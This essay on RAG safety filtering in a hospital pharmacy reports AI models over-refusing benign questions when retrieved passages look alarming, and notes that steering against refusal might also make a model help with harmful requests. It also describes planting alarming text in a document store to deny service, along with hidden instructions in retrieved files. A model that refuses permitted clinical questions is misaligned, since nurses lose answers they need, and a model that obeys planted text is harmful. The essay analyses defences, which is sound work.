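The result also gives some support for screening. The harmful passages in RagRefuse were in fact harmful, and a retrieval filter that removed them might have prevented many of the model's refusals. Screening becomes a problem when the filter can't distinguish such a passage from an approved paragraph on overdose. RagRefuse doesn't test that, because it has no category for text that is alarming but legitimate.

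Some of the refusals may not have been errors. The prompt limited the models to the information in the passages. When the question was benign but every passage was harmful, the passages may not have contained an answer, and a reply that said so was following the prompt. However, the judge's guidelines list "I don't have" as a common sign of refusal, and they count a reply as an indirect refusal if it states that the question cannot be answered and then suggests something else. The Llama model's true over-refusal rate is therefore probably lower than 53.4%.

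It is hard to say how much lower. Qwen answered nearly all the same questions, which suggests that the passages didn't force a refusal. But the model may have ignored the instruction and answered from its training. Maskey and colleagues credit Qwen's low rate to its being a reasoning model that reflects before it answers, which is doubtful because Qwen1.5-7B is an ordinary chat model. It is safer to conclude that two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same passages, so the pharmacy would have to test its own model.

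### Steering the model away from refusal

The same paper proposes a remedy that changes the model's internal state while it writes. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, or hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers averaged these states at one layer over cases in which the model answered a benign question from benign passages. They did the same for cases in which it refused a benign question because of contaminated passages. Subtracting the second average from the first gave them a direction, v, that points from refusing towards answering. As the model generates each token, the method changes the hidden state h to

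h′ = h + αv

where α controls the strength of the push. The model needs no retraining. With this change, over-refusal fell from 53.4% to 4.3% for the Llama model and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen.

The method might do worse on new questions than these numbers suggest. The researchers chose the layer and the value of α by trying combinations on part of the test set used to report the results, and keeping the one that produced the most direct answers.

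More seriously, the results table covers only benign questions. The paper claims that the method preserves legitimate refusals, but the table has no refusal rate for harmful questions before or after steering. A model that answered every question, including harmful ones, would score zero on over-refusal. The search for good settings also rewarded only answers, so it would not have penalised steering strong enough to make the model help with a harmful request. The researchers assembled a set of harmful questions but did not use them in the formula for v.

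The steering vector v was calculated from answered cases that all had benign passages and refused cases that all had contaminated ones, so it may partly capture the difference between safe and harmful passages. Steering along it might therefore make the model treat harmful passages as safe. This would reduce over-refusal, but it is risky in a system that retrieves text from many writers. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which a pharmacy that rents a model through a provider's interface generally doesn't have.

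### Refusals as a way to deny service

If alarming text in a passage can cause a refusal or a block, somebody could plant such text to stop a system from answering legitimate questions. Maskey and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, SafeRAG, that includes attacks of this kind. The pharmacy would face a denial of service, in which the assistant still runs but nurses can't get answers about a medicine. The same thing could happen by accident if the hospital adds an incident report with a graphic account of an overdose and the search keeps returning it alongside the leaflet.

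The damage depends on what the filter does when it flags a passage. If it stops the whole request, anyone who can add a document can block every question that retrieves it. If it removes only the flagged passage, the nurse can still get an answer from the others. Screening everything is compatible with either design, but the second is much more resistant to this kind of sabotage. Even then, planted text may crowd useful passages out of the search results before the filter removes it.

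Exempting the committee's leaflets wouldn't help much here. The planted document would come from somewhere else, so the filter would still flag it. If the filter screened all the passages together, it might stop the request even though the leaflet was exempt.

### Can the defenders reduce the cost?

Defenders of universal screening usually propose making the filter less strict, masking part of a text instead of blocking all of it, or sending doubtful cases to a person.

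A more permissive threshold is the easiest remedy. Graphwise recommends that administrators adjust the provider's safety settings if refusals persist. The pharmacy could keep a strict threshold for users' questions and choose a looser one for retrieved passages, while still treating every source alike. But a looser threshold for passages wouldn't distinguish the nurse from the visitor in distress, and it would let in more of the harmful text that screening is meant to stop, including text added by careless or malicious writers.

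Masking works well if the objectionable part is incidental. Removing a patient's name from an incident report, for example, leaves the report just as useful to most readers. Masking the leaflet would remove exactly what the nurse wants, and could be dangerous if the remaining text reads like complete advice.

Human review is the best of these replies. A pharmacist can see at once that the overdose paragraph is ordinary safety information. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to human reviewers by default, and that operators prioritise reviewing incidents that triggered a guardrail. However, they also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, where a delay may not matter much, whereas waiting for a reviewer on a ward at night carries its own risk.

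How much work this creates depends on when the review takes place. Suppose the earlier store of 4,000 passages receives 1,000 harmless questions a day and the system retrieves five passages for each. At Llama Guard's false positive rate, reviewing at ingestion would mean checking about 300 flagged passages once, which is tedious but feasible. Reviewing at query time would interrupt about 320 questions every day, if the errors were independent. At the rate of OpenAI's model, there would be eight passages to check once or ten interrupted questions a day. Reviewing at ingestion is more practical unless the filter is very accurate or the store changes constantly.

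But a review at ingestion is only useful if the system stores the result. Even after the pharmacist approves the overdose paragraph, the filter will flag it again the next time a nurse asks. If the system lets it through because of that approval, the pharmacy has created an exemption based on a decision that can become outdated like any other. Otherwise, the pharmacist has to approve the same paragraph again for every nurse who needs it.

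## The case for exempting content by its source

The pharmacy could avoid these repeated approvals with a standing rule that text from the committee's own leaflets skips the self-harm filter. This exemption by source would also cover paragraphs nobody had in mind when granting it, so it depends on trust in the people and process behind the leaflets.

The main argument for the rule is that the committee has more information than the filter uses. Its members know the medicine, the wards and the mistakes that staff tend to make, and they read the whole leaflet before approving it. A general-purpose filter works only from the words, so it gives a paragraph the same score whether it came from the committee or from an anonymous forum, even though the pharmacy has good reason to treat the two differently.

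### What a flag is worth

A short calculation shows why the source matters. Suppose that one in every thousand passages in the committee's leaflets is harmful in a way the filter looks for. Suppose too that the filter performs on passages as Llama Guard 3 1B did on medical questions, flagging 98.6% of the harmful ones and 7.4% of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged passage is really harmful is then

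P(harmful | flagged) = (0.001 × 0.986) / (0.001 × 0.986 + 0.999 × 0.074) ≈ 0.013

Only about one flag in 76 would be correct. If the same filter screened web pages in which one passage in ten was harmful, about 60% of its flags would be correct.

If all 4,000 passages in the pharmacy's store came from the committee, about four would be harmful. The filter would flag nearly all of those, along with about 296 harmless ones. Exempting the source would let both groups through. The exemption is worthwhile if letting one harmful passage through does less harm than wrongly blocking about 75 harmless ones. Whether it does could easily differ between the wards and the public website.

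Harmful passages are more common among those the filter flags, as defenders of universal screening point out, but here the rate rises only from 0.1% to 1.3%, which is still low. The weak point in the calculation is the 0.1% figure, which can't be determined from a label. The pharmacy could estimate it by having a pharmacist review the flagged passages once. The estimate would stop being valid if somebody later planted text under the committee's name.

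Looking up a source label also takes far less computing than running a filter that is itself a language model. The outcome is easier to predict, because the same label and rule always give the same result. An auditor has more rules to keep track of than under universal screening, but can work out what each rule should have done.

### From the committee's approval to the filter

The rule works only if the system knows which passages really came from the committee. *Data Provenance*, a page in the security guide of the American research institute RAND, notes that tracking of a document's origin typically begins at ingestion. The pharmacy therefore needs authenticated ingestion, which lets only people who have proved their identity add documents under the committee's name. Otherwise, anyone who can upload a file can type "pharmacy committee" in the source field.

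RAND lists hashes, digital signatures and certificates among the ways to validate a document. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text, and changing even one character of the text produces a different code. A signature combines the hash with a private key that only the signer holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A certificate links that public key to a named person or organisation. For a passage p with metadata m, such as its source, version and approved use, the signature is

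s = Sign(private key, hash(p, m))

When the search returns the passage, the system computes the hash again and checks the signature s with the public key. If somebody has altered the dose, or changed the approved use from "ward staff" to "public", the check fails and the passage goes to the filter like any other text. A plain source tag is simpler, but anyone who can write to the database can change it. It may be good enough if very few people have that access.

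The committee signs a whole leaflet, but the system retrieves passages, and the leaflet's signature won't match a passage on its own. The ingestion software could sign each passage after cutting, but that signature would show only that the software had processed the passage, which could have come from a planted document. It is better to keep the signed leaflet and have the system check that each passage appears in it word for word. The pharmacy could also require the system to return the whole paragraph, so that it doesn't give the dose without the advice to ring for help.

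A signature remains mathematically valid after the committee withdraws a leaflet, so the system also has to check a current list of approvals. A leaflet with a valid signature can also give the wrong dose.

The last step is to apply a rule to the result. The pharmacy could skip the filter entirely for signed passages, ignore one category of harm, raise the threshold, or record flags without blocking anything. A narrow rule seems best for the leaflet. If the signature is valid, the approval is current and the reader has logged in as ward staff, the system ignores self-harm flags on that passage but still checks for hidden instructions. The committee assessed the clinical content but probably didn't look for hidden text in the file, so its approval doesn't justify skipping that check.

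RAND also mentions citation counts and institutional affiliation as signals for scoring a source's trustworthiness. These measure reputation, which is a poor basis for an exemption. A widely cited guideline could be ten years old, and perhaps nobody at the hospital has approved it.

### A trusted-source list that exempts nothing

Some software has a setting for trusted sources that doesn't exempt them from any checks. *llmshieldr* (Chakraborty, 2026) is a small package for the programming language R that checks prompts, retrieved passages and answers. Its project page describes it as experimental and as an independent learning project, written partly with the help of a language model. It is a useful example because anyone can inspect it, but it is little evidence of common practice.

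According to llmshieldr's *RAG Pipeline*, the package runs its normal rules on every retrieved passage, even those from sources on the operator's trusted_sources list. Passages from unlisted sources get an extra finding of medium severity. If the operator supplies no list, the package treats every source as trusted.

llmshieldr's *Policy Design* gives the arithmetic. A medium finding adds 0.3 to a passage's score and a high one adds 0.6. By default, the package redacts matched words once the score reaches 0.40 and blocks the passage above 0.75. Some rules demand redaction or blocking regardless of the score. Where a rule leaves the decision to the score, the source has the following effect.

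| Other finding in the passage | Listed source | Unlisted source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, allowed | 0.3, allowed |
| One medium | 0.3, allowed | 0.6, redacted |
| One high | 0.6, redacted | 0.9, blocked |

The middle row would let the pharmacy build a weak exemption by source. The pharmacy could add a medium-severity rule for overdose terms and set that rule's action to "allow". The committee's paragraph would then score 0.3 and pass intact, while the same paragraph from an unlisted web page would score 0.6 and lose the matched words. A new rule redacts by default, so both copies would lose the words unless the pharmacy changed that setting. Both copies would also lose the words under the package's built-in policy for pharmaceutical work, which starts redacting at 0.3.

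In this step, the package compares the value in a source column with the list but doesn't check a signature, so anyone who can write an approved name in that column gets the better treatment.

According to Chakraborty's manual, the package uses the list only when it scans retrieved passages. When it later scans the model's answer, it applies its rules regardless of which passages the model drew on, so a sentence about overdose gets the same score whether it came from the committee or from the web page.

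### Why an answer doesn't inherit the label

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts access control, which decides at one point whether a program may use something, with information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and tracks them as the program processes it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites Dorothy Denning's 1976 work for the idea that labels describe data throughout its life in a system. In 1977, Kenneth Biba applied a similar idea to integrity, meaning how far the system can trust the data. As *SPA* (2026) summarizes his rule, low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs.

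Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply these labels to AI agents, which are systems in which a model takes actions through other software. In the simplest version, each piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the two are ordered

T ⊑ U

Information may flow in the direction of the symbol. Trusted text may go into an untrusted document, but untrusted text may not go into a document that is supposed to stay trusted. When a program combines several inputs, the result is only as trustworthy as the least trusted of them. Applied to a RAG answer, the rule is

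label(answer) = lowest of label(passages), label(question), label(model's own knowledge)

where "lowest" means least trusted. A single untrusted input makes the answer untrusted.

*SPA* describes how Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, does this. FIDES combines the labels of everything shown to the planner, the model that decides what to do next, and checks each later tool call against the combined label. On that description, the label covers what the planner has been shown but not what it learned in training. A drug dose needs the third term in the formula because the model may supply a figure it learned in training, which nobody at the pharmacy has reviewed.

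Under this rule, no answer that a model composes freely inherits the leaflet's approval. A supporter of source exemptions could reply that the theory is too strict here, because FIDES guards actions that an attacker might try to trigger, such as sending an email, and displaying a summary to a nurse is usually less dangerous. The objection is reasonable, but the label is no reason to block the answer. It means only that the committee's approval doesn't cover the answer, so the output filter should check it like any other. The retrieval filter can still exempt the passage.

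The theory also allows people to make exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes endorsement, a technical term for vouching, in which selected untrusted data counts as trusted for a defined purpose. The committee endorses a draft when approving it as a leaflet for ward staff, and somebody could endorse an answer the same way.

### The leaflet quoted, summarised and mixed

Suppose first that the assistant quotes the leaflet. If a program copies the approved paragraph from the store and displays it unchanged, the wording stays trusted because the model didn't write any of it. If the model generates the quotation itself, the system has to compare it with the approved text character by character, since one wrong digit can change the dose.

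Even in an exact quotation, the choice of paragraph is untrusted, because the question and the model both influenced it. The committee vouched for the words but had no say in which question they would be used to answer, so an authentic paragraph could reach the visitor in distress.

Now suppose that the nurse asks for a summary. The leaflet is trusted, but the committee hasn't approved her question or the model's own knowledge, so

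label(summary) = lowest of T, U, U = U

The summary may well be correct, but it may also leave "in 24 hours" out of the dose limit. A pharmacist could review and approve it, which makes sense for common questions because the pharmacy can store the approved summary and quote it later. That isn't practical for a summary the model writes during a conversation. A grounding check could approve such summaries automatically, but the exemption would then be only as reliable as the check.

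Costa and colleagues also allow a finer label that holds a set of users instead of one of the two values. The pharmacy could use this set to record everyone who may have influenced a text. The summary's label would then list both the nurse and the committee, and the hospital could treat the summary differently from a text that an anonymous visitor had influenced. The model's own knowledge would still need an entry, and it isn't obvious whom to name.

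In the third case, the search returns the leaflet and a web page about a stronger version of the same medicine, and the model answers with both in its context. Because the web page is untrusted, the answer would be untrusted even if somebody had approved the question and the model. The model may have used only the leaflet, but the system can't easily tell, because a model processes its context as a single stream of tokens that may combine several sources, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out.

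The same paper discusses softer labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. These could help when an answer draws almost entirely on the leaflet, but they are a poor fit for doses, because a single digit from the web page could be the most dangerous part of the answer despite being a tiny share of it.

If a label covers everything in the model's context, a web page retrieved for a question the nurse asked ten minutes ago also lowers the label on every later answer while the page remains in the conversation history. The system could start each question about medicines with an empty history, but it would then lose the record of which patient she was asking about.

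Another solution is to keep the sources apart. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes the Dual LLM pattern, which the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context. The pharmacy could do something similar by using one model call to answer from the leaflet and another to summarise the web page, then showing the nurse both results under separate headings. She would have to reconcile them herself, but she would know which one came from the committee's leaflet.

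Confidentiality needs its own label, and Costa and colleagues pair it with a label for trust. An approved leaflet is trusted and public, an approved incident report is trusted and secret, and a web page is untrusted and public. An answer that draws on both the report and the web page is untrusted and secret, which is the worst combination. If a source exemption were based only on approval, the incident report could pass the filter and reach staff who have no right to read it.

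### OpenAI's rule on text that users supply

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, permits some uses of restricted content depending partly on who supplied it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 edition restricted content such as hazardous information and sensitive personal data, but allowed the model to transform it when the user had provided it. For example, a pharmacist could paste in an incident report with a patient's details and ask for a shorter version.

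The permission excludes sexual content involving minors, which the model must not produce even when transforming text supplied by the user or anyone else.

OpenAI published the current edition on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists changes concerning the document's five core values, the use of context and memory, human oversight, side effects and style. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. Neither source suggests that OpenAI has dropped the rule on transformations, but this evidence is indirect, so a pharmacy that plans to rely on the rule should check the current wording.

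The permission doesn't appear to cover retrieved text. In Mowshowitz's summary it applies to content that the user provided, whereas the system fetches retrieved passages. Retrieved text often reaches a model as tool output, but OpenAI's rules for tool outputs deal with whether the model should follow instructions in them. The first edition, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, assumed that tool outputs and file attachments contained untrusted data and told the model to treat any instructions in them as information. Under the more flexible October 2025 edition, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), models may in some cases treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, provided this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. A model might therefore follow the steps in a retrieved manual, but that doesn't permit it to reproduce a patient's details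 from a retrieved report.

There is good reason to keep the permission narrow, because retrieval can show people text they have never seen. A summary reveals little to someone who pasted in a report, since they already have it. But if the assistant fetches the incident report for a junior nurse, the system has disclosed the patient's details. The pharmacy therefore has to justify its exemption by arguing that the committee approved the text for these particular readers, not by analogy with OpenAI's rule.

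The rule applies to the model's refusals, not to a filter's blocks, since OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a framework for model behaviour. The rule also does not guarantee that the model will comply. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition.

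A pharmacy can test its own model by turning the filter off and submitting the same passage in two ways, pasted into the question and as a retrieved document. If the model refuses the retrieved copy more often, exempting the source from the filter won't be enough to get the leaflet to the nurse.

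## The case for exempting content by what it says

If the pharmacy exempts the committee's leaflets by source, every passage in them that the filter would have flagged gets through. In the earlier calculation, that was about 300 passages, about four of them harmful. A pharmacist could instead read all 300 and exempt by content, allowing the 296 or so that are acceptable and leaving the rest blocked. The argument for this is that the committee approved a specific text rather than a publisher, so only that text should pass.

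A rule that exempts text matching an approved list doesn't depend on a label that somebody could forge. If a contractor plants a document under the committee's name, its harmful sentences don't match anything on the list, and the filter treats them like any other text. The rule can also apply to the model's answer, which doesn't inherit the leaflet's label but may contain its words. The pharmacy still has to decide how closely a text must match an approved one to be exempt.

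### Matching the exact passage

The strictest test compares hashes. When the committee approves a passage p, the software stores hash(N(p)), where N is a normalising step that removes trivial differences such as double spaces and line breaks. When the search returns a passage p′, the system exempts it only if hash(N(p′)) is on the approved list.

*Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) uses similar matching to decide when a RAG system can reuse an old answer. The software hashes the normalised text of each retrieved passage and records the version of its source, so it can detect when the evidence behind the old answer has changed. It uses SHA-1, which is adequate for spotting duplicates but a poor choice for an exemption, because researchers have shown how to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

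If somebody changes a comma in the overdose paragraph, its hash changes and it loses its exemption, so the filter may block it again when the nurse needs it. If an engineer changes the length at which the software cuts passages, nearly every hash in the store changes and nearly all the exemptions are lost at once, even though the leaflets themselves stay the same.

More normalising would prevent some of these failures, but stripping all punctuation turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg", so a paragraph with a tenfold error in the dose would still match the approved one and stay exempt. As with signatures, a match doesn't show that the approval is current, so somebody has to take superseded paragraphs off the list.

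### Counting the copied words

Hashes are little use for answers, since a model that rewords one phrase produces a different hash. A more tolerant test measures verbatim coverage, the share of the answer that the model copied from approved text:

c = matched words / all words

A word counts as matched if it belongs to a run of, say, eight or more words from an approved passage. Without a minimum length, almost every word would match something. The system exempts the answer if c reaches a threshold such as 0.90.

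Suppose the assistant writes 120 words about the leaflet's medicine and 108 of them are copied. Then c = 108/120 = 0.90, and the answer passes. The other 12 words could be "If that does not help, you can safely take twice the dose." A higher threshold wouldn't reliably catch this, because c rises as the assistant quotes more of the leaflet around the bad advice. In a 300-word answer with the same 12 words added, c = 288/300 = 0.96.

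Deleting a word can be as dangerous as adding one. If the model drops "not" from the middle of a long approved sentence, the words on either side still count as copied, so c can stay at 1 even though the advice is reversed.

Shah's system has a looser test of this kind. It rejects a stored answer if fewer than 60% of the answer's distinct content words appear anywhere in the new passages. This test accounted for most of the benefit in Shah's experiments, where removing it raised the share of questions that got a wrong stored answer by about 12 percentage points. It would be a bad test for doses, though, because it ignores word order and skips anything shorter than three characters, so "4 g", "8 g" and "no" have no effect on the score.

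Exempting matched sentences would be safer than exempting whole answers. The filter would read the entire answer for context but could block it only for words outside the matched sentences. This requires a filter that identifies which words triggered it, and many filters return only one verdict for the whole text.

### Taking the copying away from the model

Models are unreliable at quoting. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) asked three fairly small models to put quotations in brackets, then measured the share that appeared word for word in the source. Their interest was aircraft maintenance, where a paraphrase of a certified manual may not count as following it. On one set of medical questions, 37.1% of Mistral-Nemo's quotations matched the source exactly. On another, 96.4% of Qwen3-4B's did.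 Some of the altered quotations may have been harmless rewordings, but a nurse couldn't tell which ones from the quotations alone.

Signé and colleagues then constrained the models. Once a model opens a bracket, the software sets the probability of every next token to zero unless that token continues a run of text in a retrieved passage or closes the bracket. With this constraint, 98.1% to 100% of quotations were verbatim. The few failures seem to have occurred when a model produced the bracket and the next letter as a single token, which didn't trigger the constraint. On the longest medical documents, answers took about six seconds instead of about two.

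Even an exact quotation can mislead under this method, because it may start and stop anywhere. For example, a model could reverse a sentence's meaning by starting the quotation just after the word "not". This is another reason to require the whole paragraph.

A simpler solution is to have the model point to the text and let ordinary software fetch it. *Deterministic Quoting*, by mattyyeung, describes a system in which the model cites a reference for each passage. The software discards the model's version of the quotation, looks up the reference in a database and displays the stored text on a blue background. The model's commentary appears on white. In a preliminary test with 60 questions, everything on blue was verbatim, and the quotation was relevant 92% of the time. A filter could exempt the blue text and still check the white text.

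Ive, Jozsa and colleagues went further in *SafeLLM* (2026) and removed the commentary. They numbered the lines of British clinical guidelines, asked models which lines answered a question, and had software assemble the answer from those lines. They did this because small inaccuracies in doses or contraindications can harm patients. This method did better than asking models to copy the text, and its answers contained up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers.

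The missing terms are a concern because leaving out information can be as harmful as inventing it. When Ive and colleagues told models to select the smallest safe set of sentences, the answers became more precise but systematically left out relevant material. For the leaflet, an answer could give the dose but omit the signs of overdose, and coverage would still be 100% because every word in the answer would be approved.

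### Similar wording, opposite meaning

A similarity test would also let paraphrases through. The system compares the directions of two embedding vectors, u for the new text and v for the approved one:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that two texts are close in meaning. The system would exempt any text that scored above some threshold, such as 0.90, against an approved passage.

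Suppose the leaflet warns that two medicines "must not be taken together", and the model writes that they "may be taken together". Embedding models often give such sentences similar embeddings. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. In one model, the similarity score was 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase in eight of the nine models tested, and the two scored equally in the other. With scores like these, any similarity threshold that admits the paraphrase also admits the negation.

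Beyond that one sentence, Cao tested eight models on a larger set, where they had to pick a true paraphrase over a negated copy. They succeeded 77% of the time on average. On a harder test with antonyms and double negatives, they averaged 59%, where guessing would give 33%. Of the three bigger models, which were built on large language models, one scored 82%, but the other two did no better than the average of the smaller ones. Giving more weight to the parts of the vector that respond to negation raised the best score, but only to about 87%.

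The problem persists in more recent work. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that a pair of long sentences differing by two words scored 0.96, and that negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. Small changes are particularly hard to detect this way in large blocks of text, such as a leaflet passage. Clinical writing often depends on such changes. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) gives examples of scan reports whose conclusions differ only by the word "no".

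Developers can train embedding models to respond better to negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tried this with examples generated by a language model. The pharmacy would then have to check that the model also responds to a changed digit.

Comparing words instead of embeddings has the same weakness. One common measure of near-duplication divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the total number of distinct words across both. If a paragraph has 100 distinct words, replacing "must not" with "may" produces a version that shares 98 of 101 words with the original, a score of 0.97.

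A text that almost matches an approved passage may be an altered copy, which is a reason to check it more carefully rather than let it through. Similarity is more useful for finding the approved passage, so that a program can show a pharmacist the exact differences.

### A bank of approved answers

For common questions, the pharmacy could use stored answers instead of generated ones. The committee would approve a set of questions and answers, and when a new question resembled a stored one, the system would return the stored answer word for word. A hash can confirm that the answer hasn't changed. This set differs from a library of labelled examples, which helps a classifier reach a verdict but doesn't exempt any content from filtering. The system still relies on similarity, but now to compare questions, so a matching error can't alter the dose, though it can return the approved dose for the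 wrong question.

*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type at Apple. The system stores answers that larger models or human reviewers have vetted in advance, and returns one when a new question's similarity to a stored question reaches a threshold. A strict threshold misses some rewordings, so "What's the word on my dog having honey?" may not match "Can my dog have honey?" A looser threshold returns more wrong answers.

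The proposed solution is to have a language model judge the doubtful cases in the background. It reads the new question, the stored question and the stored answer, and decides whether the answer fits. If it does, the next person who asks gets the vetted answer. In simulations, this increased the share of requests served with vetted answers by up to 136% for conversations and 290% for searches. However, the simulations used the benchmark's own labels as the judge's decisions, so they assume a judge that always agrees with those labels. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 pairs. That is encouraging, but with so small a sample, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 5%.

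The simulations used thresholds with an error rate of roughly 1–2%. At that rate, 10 to 20 of the pharmacy's 1,000 daily questions would get the answer to a different question. Suppose the bank contains "What is the maximum daily dose?" and a nurse asks, "How much can he have in a day with liver disease?" The wording is close, but the standard answer could be dangerous. A judge that compares the details of the two questions should pick up the difference if the nurse mentions the liver disease.

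Shah's experiments seem to show that reusing answers is far riskier. A cache that relied on similarity alone gave wrong stored answers to 15% to 35% of queries in five of six settings built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. But in one of those settings, users repeated earlier questions exactly, and about 15% of queries still got a wrong answer. Matching can hardly have caused those errors. More likely, the model's original answers were wrong and the cache repeated them. A committee that checks each answer before storing it should prevent many of these errors.

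Approved answers can still go out of date. Shah's worst HotpotQA result, 35%, came from a setting in which numbers in the source documents had changed since the system stored its answers. Each answer in the pharmacy's bank should record the leaflet version it came from, and the system should withdraw it when the committee issues a new version.

### Numbers that a filter should not mask

Filters for personal data already routinely exempt specific content. For example, a pharmacy's leaflet might tell readers to ring an official helpline after an overdose. A filter that masks telephone numbers would remove the number but leave the instruction to ring it, so the pharmacy needs a way to exempt that one number.

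Presidio, Microsoft's software for detecting personal data, has an allow list of terms that it should not identify as personal data. In Microsoft's *Example 13*, Presidio flags two website addresses in a sentence, then flags only one after the developer adds the other to the list. Amazon Macie, which looks for sensitive information in stored files, has a similar feature. AWS's *Allow lists* suggests using it for an organisation's public phone numbers.

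According to AWS, Macie ignores text only if it matches a complete entry, regardless of capitalization. A helpline number written with hyphens would not match an entry written with spaces, so the pharmacy would have to list both or supply a pattern that covers every format. A pattern for all numbers with the hospital's prefix would be too broad because it could also expose a doctor's direct line.

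These lists work well for the helpline number because it is public no matter who asks or where it appears. Whether other terms should be shown depends more on context. If the pharmacy lists "Parkinson" so that the filter stops masking the name of the disease, the filter may also stop masking the surname of a patient called Parkinson. The maximum dose is harder to handle with a list because whether to show it can depend on the reader's state of mind.

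### Approved words in the wrong answer

Like a source label, a match with approved text doesn't show that the text suits the question. If a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a toddler and the system returns the adult dose from the leaflet, the passage matches its hash and coverage is complete, but the parent may take that dose as advice for the child.

Leaving out a sentence from approved text can also change the meaning of the rest. Suppose the leaflet says, "Ask a pharmacist before combining this medicine with a sleeping tablet. An antacid is different. You can take it at the same time." If the system selects only the first and third sentences, "it" seems to mean the sleeping tablet, even though every word is approved and in its original order.

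Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often this happens. Human reviewers examined 1,600 news summaries produced by 16 systems that only copied sentences or parts of sentences, and found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. One summary joined a line about 200 dead climbers to a phrase about clearing rubbish, implying that they died clearing it, when they had died trying to reach the summit of Everest.

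Most of the problems were less serious than that. The most common, in 15.4% of summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" with nothing clear to refer to. Pronouns that referred to the wrong thing affected 3.9%, false connections between statements 1.1%, and other misleading selections 4.9%. The summaries came from older systems working on news, so the rates may not apply to a current model choosing lines from a leaflet. But the method with the fewest problems took the first three sentences of each article, which supports quoting the leaflet in continuous paragraphs.

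Supporters of content exemptions can reply that the exemption covers only the text, so the system can still screen the question. In QnABot, for instance, the optional question filter from AWS runs even when the reply is a stored answer that no language model wrote. The pharmacy could exempt the overdose paragraph and still run a filter on the visitor's message about seeing no way forward. If that filter detected the distress, the system could offer support and withhold the paragraph.

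This works when the question alone shows the danger. It doesn't help the parent, who asks an innocent question about a toddler and gets approved text as the answer. A question filter would pass the question and the exemption would pass the answer, because the mistake is in pairing them. To catch it, the system needs a check that reads the question and answer together, as Apple's judge does, and that can block approved text.

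## The case for informing the filter instead of exempting content

An exemption can't protect the parent who asked about a toddler, because it only lets more text through. The pharmacy's fourth option is to exempt nothing and give the filter more information. The filter still checks the question, the leaflet and the answer, and it can block any of them. Before the filter decides, the system retrieves relevant material, such as a similar case that a pharmacist has already judged or the clause that applies from the hospital's policy on patient information.

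On this view, the filter wrongly blocked the overdose paragraph for the nurse because it had too little information. Better information might correct that error and still let the filter withhold the paragraph from the visitor in distress. It might also help with text that nobody has approved, such as the model's paraphrase of the leaflet.

The simplest way to inform the filter needs no retrieval. In a tutorial on moderating RAG systems, NVIDIA puts a written policy into the prompt of the filter Llama Guard. The policy lists what text should not do and what it can do. For example, text should not help people plan violence but can give information about it. The pharmacy could add that patient leaflets can list the signs of an overdose. Adding hundreds of such rulings would be impractical, because the filter would have to process them all every time. With retrieval, the collection of rulings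 can grow while the filter processes only the few that seem relevant.

### Judged examples beside the text

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter from Meta that much of the later work refers back to. The filter has a library of short texts, each with a label (safe or unsafe), an embedding and a brief explanation of the label. It embeds the user's prompt and retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. A version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for this task then receives the prompt and the four examples. The filter's score is the probability that the model's first word will be "unsafe".

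Chen and colleagues trained the filter on CoPro, a public collection of prompts for image generators, and drew 7,050 library examples from the same collection. They then tested it on two other collections, I2P++ and UD, and measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags. Moving the threshold usually raises one and lowers the other. The area summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number, which is 1 for a perfect filter.

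With its original library, the filter scored 0.229 on I2P++ and 0.917 on UD. Adding 1,691 examples from parts of the two datasets that weren't used in the test raised the scores to 0.791 and 0.985, without retraining the model. The researchers estimate that a change to the library takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining usually takes days to weeks.

The jump on I2P++ may overstate the method's benefit. The dataset combines unsafe prompts with ordinary photo captions that the researchers assumed were safe. Prompts and captions probably differ in style, so some of the new examples may have only helped the filter tell one from the other. On unaltered text from CoPro, the dataset used to train the filter, a similar model without retrieval also scored a perfect 1. The examples seem to help most when the material is unlike the filter's training data, as it is for the pharmacy.

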